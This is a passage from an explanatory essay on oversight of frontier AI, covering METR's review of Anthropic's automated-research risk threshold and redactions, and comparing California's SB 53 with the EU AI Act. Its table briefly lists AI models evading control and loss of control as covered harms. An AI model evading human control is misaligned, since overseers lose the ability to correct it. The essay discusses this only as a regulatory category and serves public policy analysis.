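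The estimated factor was 1.97, just under the doubling that Anthropic had set as its threshold for treating automated research as a serious risk. Because the estimate had wide uncertainty, Anthropic would count as having crossed the threshold only if it had to prove that it hadn't. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

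Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR quotes the company's explanation that the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because publishing faster methods could increase the danger. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR says in a passage quoted by Brinsa.

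How far people can rely on that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the models. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

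Someone with the legal power to demand the evidence could see it without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regulator could review such evidence routinely, without depending on a company's goodwill for access.

### Laws in California and the European Union

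California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to provide some evidence about extreme risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the Act.

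| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful supervision, or evades control | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The Code singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
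| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Evidence required | A public safety framework, summaries of risk assessments for new models, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Testing and reduction of systemic risks. Under the Code, a report to the EU's AI Office on why the remaining risks are acceptable |
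| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | Took effect on 1 January 2026 | Duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 |

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the EU AI Act.

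The EU's approach is closer to a safety case. Developers who sign the Code promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and they must explain that judgement and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must usually also involve independent evaluators. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, but sets no maximum level of risk. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

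Unlike American drug law, neither law requires a regulator's approval before release. The developer has to supply evidence, but it can usually release the model even if that evidence is inconclusive, unless the authorities intervene. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. The EU can therefore stop a dangerous release, but only if the Commission finds the problem in time.

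Both laws also put disasters of very different sizes in the same legal category. SB 53's threshold covers both a cyberattack that does just over $1 billion in damage and human extinction. Under the precaution rule, a $100 million delay is worth its cost if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. If the loss is everyone alive, valued at $1 million each, a chance above 1 in 80 million is enough. A standard of proof designed for the cyberattack would therefore be far too lenient for extinction, while one designed for extinction would stop companies from taking many risks that society could survive and learn from.
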